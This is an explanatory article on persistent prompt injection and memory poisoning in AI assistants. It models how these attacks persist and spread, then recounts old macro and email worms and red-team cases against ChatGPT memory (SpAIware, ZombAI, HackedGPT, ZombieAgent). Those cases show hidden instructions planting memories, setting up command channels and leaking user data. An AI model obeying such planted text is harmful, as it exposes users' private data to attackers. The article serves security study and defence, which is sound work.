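# Persistence, delayed activation and spread in context-poisoning attacks on AI assistants

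## How a one-time prompt injection differs from one that stays

Context poisoning is a class of attack on AI assistants in which an outsider plants instructions in text that an assistant will read. These assistants run on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many now read email, open web pages, search document folders and keep notes about their users. A planted instruction can act once and disappear when the conversation ends. But if the assistant copies it into its notes, it can come back in unrelated conversations weeks later. How long it lasts depends on how the text reaches the model and where it goes afterwards.

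### What a model works from

A language model produces an answer from its trained parameters, or weights, and from its context window, which is the text available to it at that moment. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, compares the window to working memory and counts the model's answer as part of the window.

The user's question is only a small share of that text. The rest, according to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, is a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), stored memory, the conversation so far and any documents. The software around the model joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word.

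Chatting with a model does not change its weights. When an assistant "remembers" a user's dog, its software has added a note about the dog to the context window before the model starts to answer. The note is kept in a persistent store, which is anything that outlasts a conversation and can re-enter the window, such as saved memories, indexed documents, chat history, summaries or configuration files.

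Stored text often returns to the context window through retrieval, in which the software searches the store for passages that seem relevant to the request and adds the best matches to the window. A common method converts the request and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. A user who asks for help with a July trip may get an answer based on a hotel confirmation from March that she never mentioned.

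An AI assistant writes its own saved memory. When ChatGPT gained the feature in April 2024, it took notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in 2025 that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began replacing the older design with a system built on that process. Users no longer have to ask for something to be remembered, which is convenient but also means that text can end up in memory without the user having decided that it should.

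### Instructions inside the reading matter

In an indirect prompt injection, an assistant reads content on the user's behalf and follows instructions hidden in it as if the user had given them. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One applicant's CV contains a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve him for interview, and the model may do so.

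In the first prompt injections, from September 2022, the attacker was the user. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) date the indirect form to 2023 and point out that it makes the user the victim instead. It also takes little effort to scale, since one poisoned web page can reach every user whose assistant opens it.

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form, for example in the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sets the structure of the command separately from the visitor's entry, so the database can only treat the entry as a value.

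Language models have no built-in way to separate commands from material to work on. The operator's rules, the user's request and outside content such as an applicant's CV all arrive in one sequence of tokens, which the model uses to predict the next token. Engineers can make injection harder by training a model to give priority to the operator's text or by putting markers around outside content. David C regards such measures as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with real authority that an outsider can manipulate into acting on their behalf.

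He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully close the gap. He argues this from how the models work, but one model could still resist injections far better than another. For an operator, this means some injections will get through, so it matters a good deal what they can do once inside.

### Persistence, latency and spread

A one-time injection lasts as long as its text stays in the window. The user closes the conversation and starts another, the software assembles a new window, and the CV is not in it. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, draws the contrast in much these terms in O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*: the effect of an ordinary injection typically ends with the conversation, while someone who plants a false memory may see the assistant act on it weeks later. (The damage can of course outlive the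 instruction. An email that the assistant sent stays sent.)

Persistence means that a malicious instruction outlasts the conversation in which it arrived. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Hidden in Memory*. A user asks an assistant to summarise a marketing page, and hidden text on the page leads the assistant to save a note that she prefers Brand X drinks. From then on, whenever she asks for help with shopping, its recommendations lean towards Brand X. The note is a poisoned entry, meaning an item that an attacker caused to be saved in a persistent store. Deleting the conversation may not remove it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a saved memory can survive the deletion of the chat that produced it; Claude's memory works the same way.

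Latency is the time between the writing of a poisoned entry and its first harmful effect. Suppose the false note says that the user likes exported files sent to a particular outside address. She exports nothing for six weeks. Then she asks for a spreadsheet of the quarter's accounts, and this request is the trigger that leads the assistant to send a copy to the attacker. By then she has little reason to connect the leak with a document she opened six weeks earlier, and an investigator who checks only that day's conversation will find nothing but an ordinary request. An entry can also persist with hardly any latency, as the Brand X note would if she went shopping the same afternoon.

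Spread, called lateral movement in network security, carries an attack from the first compromised assistant to other agents, applications, devices or users. For example, an email assistant reads a poisoned message and copies the hidden instruction into its draft reply, which the recipient's assistant then reads. Brodt and colleagues describe the change as a move from one infection per malicious act to many. Spread requires one infected assistant to infect another. A thousand assistants that open the same poisoned web page do not count, because the page infected each of them directly. Once assistants infect one another, the attack can continue even if the attacker takes down the original page.

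### Two ways back into the window

A stored entry does no harm until it returns to the context window. Brodt and colleagues, who treat persistence as one of seven stages in an attack, distinguish two ways the entry can return.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the entry returns only when the assistant retrieves it for a request. A poisoned email from a supplier sits in the mailbox and has no effect until the user asks something about that supplier, which may never happen. The attacker can make retrieval more likely by choosing a subject that comes up often, but he cannot guarantee it.

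In retrieval-independent persistence, the software loads the entry into every conversation, whatever the user asks. Brodt and colleagues put ChatGPT's memories and Gemini's "saved information" in this category, and say that it guarantees reactivation, whereas retrieval only makes it probable. The guarantee is only that the entry will be in the context window. The model may still ignore it, and a false preference about drinks has little relevance to a request for help with a tax form.

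A single product can have both routes. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a retrieval-based search of past chats that is visible in the conversation when it runs. It also describes an older memory design, still used by a small number of organisations, that summarises past chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new conversation outside a project. An instruction in one old chat would need a search to bring it back, unless it was included in the summary, which would carry it into every new conversation outside a project.

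ChatGPT has become harder to classify. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything the assistant should always keep in mind, which fits the retrieval-independent description well. The newer system keeps a broad summary and selects what seems relevant to each response. OpenAI states that it does not search the whole history each time, so a planted note there probably falls between the two kinds.

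An injection can also persist without relying on retrieval in agents that work on a computer's files, because many of them load certain configuration files at startup or on a schedule. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) argues that defences built to separate instructions from data do not directly address this. Text that first arrived from a web page comes back as part of the agent's own configuration, so a filter that inspects outside content may find nothing to inspect.

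### Counting the harm

A persistent attack has to clear more hurdles than a one-time injection. Pulipaka and colleagues set three conditions. The assistant must write the entry the attacker wanted (a garbled or harmless version does not count), a later conversation must bring it back into the window, and the model must then act on it. Call the chance of the first w, the chance of the second given the first r, and the chance of the third given both u. The chance that one later conversation ends in a harmful act is then

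w × r × u

and over n later conversations the expected number of harmful acts is n × w × r × u. Under retrieval-independent persistence r is 1.

In an invented example, the assistant writes the entry half the time (w = 0.5), a relevant request retrieves it 90% of the time (r = 0.9), and the model then acts on it 60% of the time (u = 0.6). Multiplying these gives 0.27 expected harmful acts per relevant conversation, compared with 0.5 in total for a one-time injection that works half the time. The persistent attack's expected total exceeds 0.5 by the second relevant conversation, and if the user has 20 such conversations over the following months, it reaches 5.4.

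The chance that this user suffers any harm has hardly changed. If the assistant never wrote the entry, nothing can come back, so the chance of any harm cannot exceed w, which is 0.5, however many conversations follow. The average is 5.4 harmful acts because half the users exposed to the attack suffer none and the other half suffer nearly 11 each.

That has consequences for defence, as the same invented case shows when one number changes at a time:

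| Case (invented figures) | Chance of any harm | Expected harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| One-time injection that works half the time | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Persistent entry, 20 relevant conversations | 0.50 | 5.4 |
| Same, but the model acts on the entry half as often | 0.50 | 2.7 |
| Same, but the assistant writes the entry half as often | 0.25 | 2.7 |

Making the model less likely to act on what it retrieves halves the number of harmful acts, but almost every infected user is still harmed at least once. Stopping half of the malicious writes to memory halves both the number of harmful acts and the number of users harmed.

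The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody notices the entry. If each harmful act instead carries a one-in-ten chance that the user spots the entry and deletes it for good, the expected number of acts falls from 5.4 to about 3.4, which is still nearly seven times the one-time figure. The number would presumably be higher for an attack that leaks files quietly, and might be lower for one that recommends the same product in every conversation.

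Pulipaka and colleagues define overall success as the writing rate multiplied by the rate of use, averaged across many documents and planted goals. This can differ from the product of the two average rates. If assistants always save one false note but never act on it, and never save a second note that they would always act on, both average rates are one half. Multiplying them suggests that attacks succeed a quarter of the time, but neither attack ever works. Multiplying separately published rates therefore gives only a rough estimate, and measuring each attack from start to finish is more reliable.

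### When each infection causes more than one other

So far the sums concern a single user. For an attack that copies itself, the useful quantity is the reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for diseases. Here it means the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes in one cycle of contacts. In its simplest form it is a product:

R = contacts per cycle × chance that a contact becomes infected

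An infected email assistant that writes to ten other assistants in a day, and infects each with a probability of 0.3, has an R of 3. If every infected assistant passes the instruction on for only one day, one case leads on average to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81. With a probability of 0.08, R is 0.8. Because this is below 1, each round is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak dies out after about five infections, including the first. When R is above 1, an attacker who infects one assistant can expect infections to keep growing without further work, at least until uninfected assistants run short, although the first case may still not infect any others.

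Persistence lowers the daily infection rate an attack needs to reach this threshold. An assistant with a poisoned memory entry can keep infecting others until the entry is removed. If it causes 0.8 new infections per day, the attack dies out when each infection lasts only a day, but if nobody cleans the memory for five days, the assistant causes four infections and the attack becomes self-sustaining. Spread depends on the total number of infections an agent causes while it is infected, so the speed of clean-up matters as much as the number of contacts.

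Published figures do not always use the simple product. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models a self-copying attack among AI agents, divides a rate of infection by a rate of clean-up:

R₀ = ln(1 + k × s) ÷ −ln(1 − c)

where k is the number of contacts per cycle, s the chance of success per contact and c the share of infected agents that operators clean in each cycle. The paper's baseline has five contacts and a clean-up rate of 5%. With an invented success rate of one half, the simple product is 2.5 and this formula gives about 24. Both describe the same outbreak, so a reader who sets one paper's 24 beside another paper's 2.5 will badly misjudge which attack is worse. If operators clean half of all infected agents in each cycle, the formula's value drops to about 1.8, which is still enough for the infection to keep going.

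The idea that clean-up sets a threshold comes from earlier work on computer viruses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises a result by Kephart and White, who modelled viruses as an epidemic on a network and found that an infection persists only when contact is frequent enough relative to cure. The same review adds that the threshold falls towards zero in scale-free networks, where a few members have an enormous number of connections and most have few. The average number of contacts is a poor guide to whether an infection will persist in such a network. If everyone's assistant in an office reads one shared mailbox, an infection could persist even though administrators would dismiss the risk based on the average.

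## Macro viruses, email worms and the Samy worm

Instructions hidden in everyday documents and messages were a security problem long before AI assistants existed. Between 1995 and 2005, four outbreaks spread through Word documents, email attachments and web profiles. People saw these as things to read, but their computers also ran the code inside them. The infected item usually came from a colleague or friend, as it does with Morris II, a self-copying prompt that researchers later built for email assistants.

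### Concept, 1995

A macro is a small program that automates work inside an application, such as unmerging every merged cell in a spreadsheet. Some Microsoft Word macros ran automatically. *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, explains that a macro named AutoOpen ran whenever a user opened the file containing it. Microsoft had turned this behaviour on by default, and users found it difficult to turn off.

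Joel McNamara wrote a demonstration macro virus in December 1994 and infected the document containing his paper on the subject, so that readers could experience it first hand. According to *Introduction to Macro Viruses*, Concept was the first macro virus to circulate in the wild, in the summer of 1995.

According to the antivirus company F-Secure, when a user opened an infected document, Concept checked Normal.dot, the template on which Word bases all documents by default. If the template contained macros with certain names, the virus treated the machine as already infected and stopped. Otherwise it copied itself into the template and replaced the "Save As" command with its own version, which added the virus to every document the user saved that way. Deleting the original document no longer removed the virus because it persisted in Normal.dot, much as a prompt injection can persist in a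 memory entry that an assistant always loads.

Concept could not choose its next victim and depended on users to pass files around, which they did frequently. CIAC pointed out that documents move between machines far more than programs do, because different people write and edit them, and that most users never scanned documents for viruses. *The Macro Virus infestation* calls Concept the most common computer virus of any kind in the world, citing the infection list kept by *Virus Bulletin*, but that ranking doesn't measure how fast Concept spread.

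The virus did no damage beyond copying itself. Hot, a related virus, wrote a date 14 days ahead into one of Word's settings files when it infected a computer, and after that date it wiped documents as the user opened them. This delay is latency in the sense used for poisoned memories, and CIAC was already using the word "trigger" for the event that sets off the damage.

Microsoft's first protection tool detected only Concept. By February 1996 the company had replaced it with one that warned about any document containing a macro. The replacement installed its own macros in Normal.dot, which CIAC described as "just like the virus". Microsoft then built a macro warning into Word itself in Office 97. F-Secure dates Concept's heyday to 1995–1997 and describes it as almost extinct since. That timing fits the arrival of the warnings, but antivirus scanners also began detecting macro viruses in those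 years and probably contributed to the decline.

### Melissa, 1999

Melissa did not wait for people to share files. Reports reached the CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, at about two o'clock on the afternoon of Friday 26 March 1999. The advisory from CERT/CC (1999) sets out what happened on an infected machine:

1. The user received an email, apparently from someone they knew, with a Word document that they had supposedly asked for. If they opened it with macros enabled, the virus ran.
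2. It lowered Word's security settings, so that later infected documents would open without a warning.
3. It looked for its own mark in the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings. If the mark was missing, it used Outlook to mail the document to the first 50 entries in every address book it could read.
4. It set the mark, which normally prevented a second mailing, and infected Normal.dot.

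Because the template then infected the user's own documents, Melissa could also mail one of those to 50 people, confidential or not.

The virus exploited no new flaw, and Word could already warn users about macros. But a warning does little when the document seems to come from a colleague answering a request.

By Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to an FAQ that CERT/CC (1999) published that May. This is a minimum, because it covers only the roughly 300 organisations from which CERT/CC had first-hand reports. *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1999) gives a total of more than one million personal computers. CERT/CC's number is the better guide to the speed of the first weekend, because the prosecutors were writing in December and had a conviction to announce.

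David L. Smith of New Jersey wrote the Melissa virus. In his federal plea, both sides agreed that it caused more than $80 million in damage, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *'Melissa' Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison*. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison.

### Why Melissa did not reach 50 to the power n

Each infected computer mails 50 people. If every message caused a new infection, the first round would add 50 infections, the second 2,500 and the third 125,000, with round n adding 50ⁿ. Three rounds would exceed CERT/CC's figure for the whole weekend, and the sixth would need more than 15 billion recipients, over twice the world's population at the time.

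But 50 is the number of messages, and most messages infected nobody. A recipient needed Word 97 or Word 2000, had to open the attachment and had to let its macros run. To pass the virus on, the computer also needed Outlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of the 50 recipients have the right software, that five of those 20 open the document with macros enabled, and that one of the five has the virus already. That leaves four new infections:

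R = 50 × 0.08 = 4

| Round | New infections if every message succeeds | New infections if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 16 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 64 |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 4,096 |
| 9 | about 2 million billion | 262,144 |

If R is 4, the running total passes 100,000 in the ninth round. That is still an epidemic, and it spreads fast if each round takes a few hours.

R does not stay at 4 either. Colleagues have many of the same contacts, so as an outbreak goes on, more of the messages reach computers that already have the virus. Melissa made this worse for itself by always taking the first 50 entries. If a thousand employees share one company directory, their computers may send 50,000 messages to the same 50 people. One site told CERT/CC that it had received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes. It would take only 640 infected computers, each mailing one address book, to produce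 that many, so the number of copies is a poor measure of the number of infections. (A few things worked in the virus's favour. A single address-book entry could be a mailing list with hundreds of members.)

Meanwhile, some sites took their mail systems offline, others filtered messages by subject line, and antivirus companies sent out updates. Microsoft, which was also infected, limited its own email. Once fewer than one message in 50 caused a new infection, R was below 1 and the outbreak shrank.

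CERT/CC regarded the filters as a stopgap that worked against one virus until somebody altered it. In May it received reports of Melissa in Word documents renamed with the .rtf extension, which scanners did not check for macros by default.

### ILOVEYOU, 2000

On Thursday 4 May 2000, people began receiving emails with the subject "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ending .vbs marks a script, a program that Windows will run when double-clicked. The University of Queensland (2000) warned its users that Windows might not display that ending, making the attachment look like a plain text file. Concept and Melissa had put code into real documents, whereas this attachment was a program whose name misled users.

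Elias Levy posted an analysis, *ILOVEYOU worm* (2000), to the security mailing list Bugtraq that morning, remarking that such a worm would not normally belong there because it exploited no new flaws. He explained that the script saved itself in three places and set Windows to run it again at every restart. According to the CERT/CC advisory (2000), it then used Outlook to mail itself to every entry in every address book, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50 per book.

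Besides spreading by email, the worm replaced certain types of files with copies of itself, including files on network drives. A colleague who double-clicked what had been a picture in a shared folder would start it again on another machine. An organisation that had cleaned up its email could therefore still have the worm on a shared drive. The worm could also send itself through a popular chat program to people who joined the same channel.

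The worm also tried to download software from four websites, and that software would have let an attacker take control of the machine. Those sites were already down when Redmond Channel Partner's *ILOVEYOU Worm Makes Enterprises Squirm* (2000) appeared that day.

CERT/CC received over 150 reports of ILOVEYOU on the first day. By five o'clock on Monday afternoon, more than 650 sites had reported over 500,000 affected systems, five times Melissa's figure for its first weekend. Mailing itself to the whole address book must have helped ILOVEYOU spread. Presumably it also helped that the worm started on a Thursday, since Melissa appeared on a Friday afternoon, when many of its recipients were about to go home. The count averages nearly 800 systems per site, so it probably comes mostly from large organisations and misses home users.

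Administrators again deleted messages by subject line. Variants with the subject "fwd: Joke", or with a subject thanking the recipient for a purchase, got past a filter that looked for "ILOVEYOU". Sites could also switch off the Windows component that runs scripts like the worm's. This worked against every variant, but it also stopped any legitimate scripts the site used.

### Samy, 2005

MySpace was then the most popular social network in the world, with over 32 million users, and it let them decorate their profiles with HTML, the markup language of web pages. HTML can contain scripts as well as formatting. MySpace filtered out the obvious ways to include a script, but Samy Kamkar, who was 19, found others. His *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*, published after the site had fixed the problem, says that MySpace seemed to allow only a few types of tag, but that some browsers would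 run a script placed in the styling information, where the filter did not catch it.

The Samy worm used cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver the attacker's code to other people's browsers. Grossman (2007), in *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses*, describes how it spread on MySpace on 4 October 2005. Samy Kamkar put the code in his profile. When a logged-in user viewed the profile, the user's browser ran the code and sent requests in the background, which MySpace accepted as the user's own. The requests added Kamkar as a friend, wrote "but most of all, samy is my hero" on the user's profile and copied the code there, where it would run in the next visitor's browser.

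The code was stored on MySpace's servers and ran in visitors' browsers. Viewing a friend's page was enough to trigger it. Nobody had to open an attachment or click past a warning, and no update to the user's computer would have prevented it. Writers Write's *Teen Hacks His Way to MySpace Popularity* quotes Kamkar on how it spread: five viewers make five new friends, and if five people view each of their profiles, that makes 25 more.

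After 13 hours, Samy had only about 2,500 friends and 6,400 friend requests, according to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*. Grossman says the worm reached more than one million profiles within the first 24 hours. To grow from roughly 9,000 to a million in the remaining 11 hours, it had to double about every hour and a half, or faster.

Grossman compares Samy's spread with that of the best-known network worms of the period, which attacked computers directly. Code Red infected 359,000 computers in its first day and Blaster 336,000. Those figures count whole computers, though, while Samy's million counts profiles on one site, altered by browsers that held the code only while the page was open. Grossman's company sold website security and stood to gain from the comparison, but his explanation of Samy's speed is convincing. Code Red guessed at network addresses, and most of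 its attempts failed, while every visit to an infected profile came from a browser that could run the code.

The same centralisation made the worm easy to stop. MySpace shut down its site, repaired the filter and cleaned the profiles. The shutdown ended the spread when only about 3% of users had the code, so the worm still had plenty of people left to infect. Melissa could not be stopped this way because nobody could switch off email. Kamkar pleaded guilty in January 2007.

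### How long the fixes took

Filters and shutdowns ended the outbreaks of 1999, 2000 and 2005 but did little to prevent further ones. Only changes to the software had a lasting effect, and these came days to decades later.

| What the outbreak relied on | Lasting change | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macros that run unannounced (Concept, 1995) | Warning for any document with macros | February 1996 as a download, then in Office 97 | About 8 months |
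| Programs that send mail through Outlook (Melissa, March 1999) | Outlook asks the user first | June 2000 | Over 14 months |
| Script attachments (ILOVEYOU, May 2000) | Outlook refuses to open them | June 2000 | 5 weeks |
| Scripts in web profiles (Samy, October 2005) | Stricter filtering by MySpace | As part of the clean-up | Days |
| Macros in files from outside (Concept, 1995) | Office blocks them by default | July 2022 | 27 years |

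After Melissa, Microsoft released a modest update in July 1999 that required Outlook users to save certain types of attachment to disk before opening them. After ILOVEYOU, Microsoft (2000) announced a bigger change on 15 May and shipped it on 8 June. This update stopped Outlook from opening about three dozen types of attachment, including scripts and programs. It also made Outlook display a prompt, with "No" as the default answer, when another program tried to read the address book or send mail.

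Microsoft's support article on the update, *OL2000*, did not list Word documents among the blocked file types. A copy of Melissa could therefore still arrive and run, and would have met its first obstacle when it tried to mail itself. This was a sensible place for an obstacle, since legitimate programs seldom need to email 50 people at once.

In an interview that Microsoft (2000) published on the day of release, Steven Sinofsky, the senior vice president in charge of Office, gave two reasons why the company had not released the update earlier. The first was that software makers cannot prepare an update until they know what attackers will target. This is hard to accept, because Melissa had used Outlook's address book in the same way 14 months before. The second was that the update broke things customers used, such as software that synchronised Outlook with handheld organisers. This is more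 persuasive, and he called reducing functionality an unprecedented step for the company. The update protected only those who installed it, until Outlook 2002 came with attachment blocking switched on.

For web pages, the lasting remedy is output filtering. Before a site displays user-submitted text, it removes everything except a short list of harmless formatting, or converts the characters that open a tag so that the browser shows them as text. CERT/CC had published an advisory on malicious HTML tags in 2000, five years before Samy, so sites were slow to apply known advice. Each site had to apply it separately and completely. In July 2006, another worm got into MySpace profiles through embedded Flash animations. Grossman reported in 2007 that more than 80% of websites still had a cross-site scripting flaw.

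Macros took the longest to deal with. By 2022 attackers used them mainly to install ransomware and other malware, which didn't require the document to copy itself. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security firm Expel, which found that macro-enabled Word documents and zipped script files together were the way in for 82% of the incidents it classed as pre-ransomware in the first quarter of that year. The share for macros alone is lower. The warnings of the 1990s had let users decide whether to run macros, and enough users kept allowing them for the attacks to work.

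Microsoft announced early in 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default, then withdrew the change after users complained. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022), the block took effect from 27 July. Office now blocks macros based on where a file came from, and a user who opens an emailed document with macros sees a notice that they have been blocked because the source is untrusted.

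## Lasting control of ChatGPT through its memory, 2024–2026

ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024 with no block on instructions from outside content, so a stranger's document could make the model save a note much as the user could. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this in May. By September he had used it to build spyware that stayed in a user's account.

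### From a web page to every later conversation

ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool, a function that its software makes available to the model. In May 2024, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* described three ways for outside content to trigger that tool. An uploaded image worked, as did a Google document mentioned in a chat, and every bullet point in the document became a memory. ChatGPT read Rehberger's web page but saved nothing at first, and the two workarounds he found succeeded only some of the time. He could also plant dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

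A false memory can mislead the user, but it doesn't send anything to the attacker. Rehberger sent data out through a flaw he had reported to OpenAI in April 2023, a year before the memory feature existed. ChatGPT can put images in its answers, including invisible ones, and the app loads each image from a web address. If the model writes the user's words into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the app sends those words to the attacker when it requests the image.

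Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* combined the two in ChatGPT's Mac app:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that contained the attacker's instructions.
2. The model saved a memory telling it to add such an image to every answer.
3. The software loaded this memory into each new conversation, as it did with all saved memories.
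4. From then on, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server.

The user had to open the page only once, and starting a new conversation did not help.

### OpenAI closed the leak but not the memory

In December 2023 OpenAI had introduced a check called url_safe, which decides whether ChatGPT may display an address or load an image from it. Each app had to request the check, and at first only the web version did. The iPhone app lacked it, and the Mac and Android apps that came out in 2024 had the same gap. Embrace The Red gives this timeline:

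| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rehberger reports the image leak |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adds url_safe to the web version |
| May 2024 | He reports that outside text can write memories, and OpenAI closes the report as a "model safety issue" |
| June 2024 | He reports the full attack, with a demonstration |
| September 2024 | OpenAI fixes the Mac app in version 1.2024.247, and he presents the attack on 20 September |

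The Mac fix came three months after the full demonstration, but 17 months after the first report of the leak. A quicker fix was possible, since Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and blocked such images in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

The September update stopped the app from sending messages out through images. Rehberger stated that a website or document could still write anything into memory. In the earlier formula, w × r × u, the update reduced u for one kind of harm and left w and r unchanged. A planted note could still give the user false facts or bias ChatGPT's advice. Because memories belong to the account, a note planted before the update presumably stayed there and could still leak messages from any other device whose app lacked the check.

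In a public comment quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research".

### Fresh instructions from a public page

SpAIware's memory contained one fixed task. In early October 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI about a more flexible attack that he called ZombAI, which he later presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference. According to Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the planted memory told ChatGPT to open a page on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and follow the instructions there. The memory also kept a running count, so that each check led to a new page. Rehberger had planned one check a day, but for the demonstration he made ChatGPT check whenever a conversation began.

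The first instruction changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Others recorded that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. ChatGPT then drew a picture based on what it remembered when an instruction told it to. This showed that Rehberger could rewrite the memory and operate ChatGPT's tools long after the first infection. He then extracted data again by finding addresses that url_safe accepted and whose owners could read the incoming requests.

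This is a command channel, which an attacker uses to send new instructions to an already compromised assistant. It needs persistence because, without a saved memory entry, the next conversation would contain no instruction to visit the attacker's page. Brodt and colleagues also describe command and control as relying on persistence the attacker has already established.

A command channel lets the attacker change instructions after infecting an assistant. The September update stopped SpAIware's memory entry from spying through the Mac app, so the attacker would have had to infect each user again with something new. With ZombAI, the attacker could post a different leak route, and every assistant that checked the page would switch to it. The attacker could also study what one victim's assistant sent back before choosing the next task. Posting nothing harmful for months would delay the attack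 for as long as the attacker wanted, whereas a fixed memory entry acts when its trigger occurs.

The channel has weaknesses. ILOVEYOU tried to download software from four websites, which were down within a day. GitHub could similarly remove Rehberger's pages, leaving the memory in place with nothing to fetch. Blocking all of GitHub, however, would inconvenience many legitimate users. ChatGPT also checked for instructions only when the user was chatting with it, and the attacker cannot be sure it will follow them. Rehberger reports in *Agent Commander* (Embrace The Red, March 2026) that other hijacked agents sometimes carried out only part of their instructions, and that one eventually ignored them.

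### A second model between the web and the memory

In November 2025 the security company Tenable published seven weaknesses under the name HackedGPT, including a way to write memories from the web despite a barrier that should have prevented it. Tenable's *HackedGPT* concludes from experiments that ChatGPT passed web addresses to a second model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories or conversation. A malicious page that took over SearchGPT therefore could not steal them.

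Tenable hid instructions in a comment under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT wrote the summary and, following the hidden instructions, ended it with new instructions addressed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT read the summary and treated those instructions as part of the conversation. Tenable used this method to make ChatGPT save a memory that caused it to leak private information with every answer, in any conversation. A display bug could hide the added instructions from the user. The information leaked through Bing links, which the url_safe check always accepted even though they forward to other sites.

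The attacker could use someone else's website if it let visitors post comments, much as Samy had used his MySpace profile. MySpace could remove scripts from profiles, but a comment filter would have to tell malicious sentences from ordinary ones.

Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on ChatGPT 4o but not on ChatGPT 5, so the evidence for lasting infection of the newer model is weaker than the headline suggests. It demonstrated its other three attack chains on ChatGPT 5, two of them on 4o as well, and states that "several" of its findings still held on ChatGPT 5.

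OpenAI's response is hard to establish. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times by mid-March, but received no answer, and the problem was not fixed. OpenAI had told Tenable to report through its bug bounty programme on BugCrowd, and Tenable had replied that it could not do so. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) also lists the Bing leak as unresolved.

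OpenAI made more progress on a third finding, a link that submitted a prompt to ChatGPT as soon as the user clicked it and could therefore tell ChatGPT directly to save a memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI rolled out a fix in April 2025, Tenable found in May that the problem persisted, and OpenAI reported further protections in July. SecurityWeek wrote that OpenAI had patched some of the seven findings.

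### Orders in the mailbox

Radware, another security company, attacked the connectors that give ChatGPT access to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two defenses that OpenAI had built by then. After using a connector, ChatGPT could not use memory in the same chat, which should have prevented a poisoned email from adding a memory entry. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory, which should have made entries like SpAIware's harmless.

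The first barrier worked in only one direction, since ChatGPT could read its memory and then open the mailbox. Radware therefore planted the memories through a file that the user shared with ChatGPT, and kept the leak instructions in an email. One memory was an instruction to read that email before answering any message and follow its instructions. Another was an instruction to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The memories contained no address for the second barrier to block.

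OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding text to a web address, so Radware supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses one after another. The requests came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user had little chance of noticing them.

Radware presents this as persistence, but it is also close to a command channel. The attacker could change the instructions without touching the memory if a newer email with the same subject could replace the first. Radware also altered a medical history stored in memory and got misleading health advice. Checking web addresses would not prevent that, because the harm is in the answer itself.

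In a press release dated 8 January, Radware (2026) calls ZombieAgent a "zero-click" attack that could fuel a worm-like campaign. The term "zero-click" fits the version in which ChatGPT finds a malicious email while doing something else in the mailbox, but the lasting version requires the user to share a file. In the worm-like spread, infected assistants only collected email addresses and sent them to the attacker's server, which then mailed out the same message, so taking down that server would have stopped the spread. Radware does not report the number of successive infections, so a reproduction number cannot be calculated.

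Radware reported the attack through BugCrowd on 26 September 2025. Radware says that BugCrowd reproduced it four days later and that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. SecurityWeek gives the same date for the fix.

### What has changed, and who confirms it

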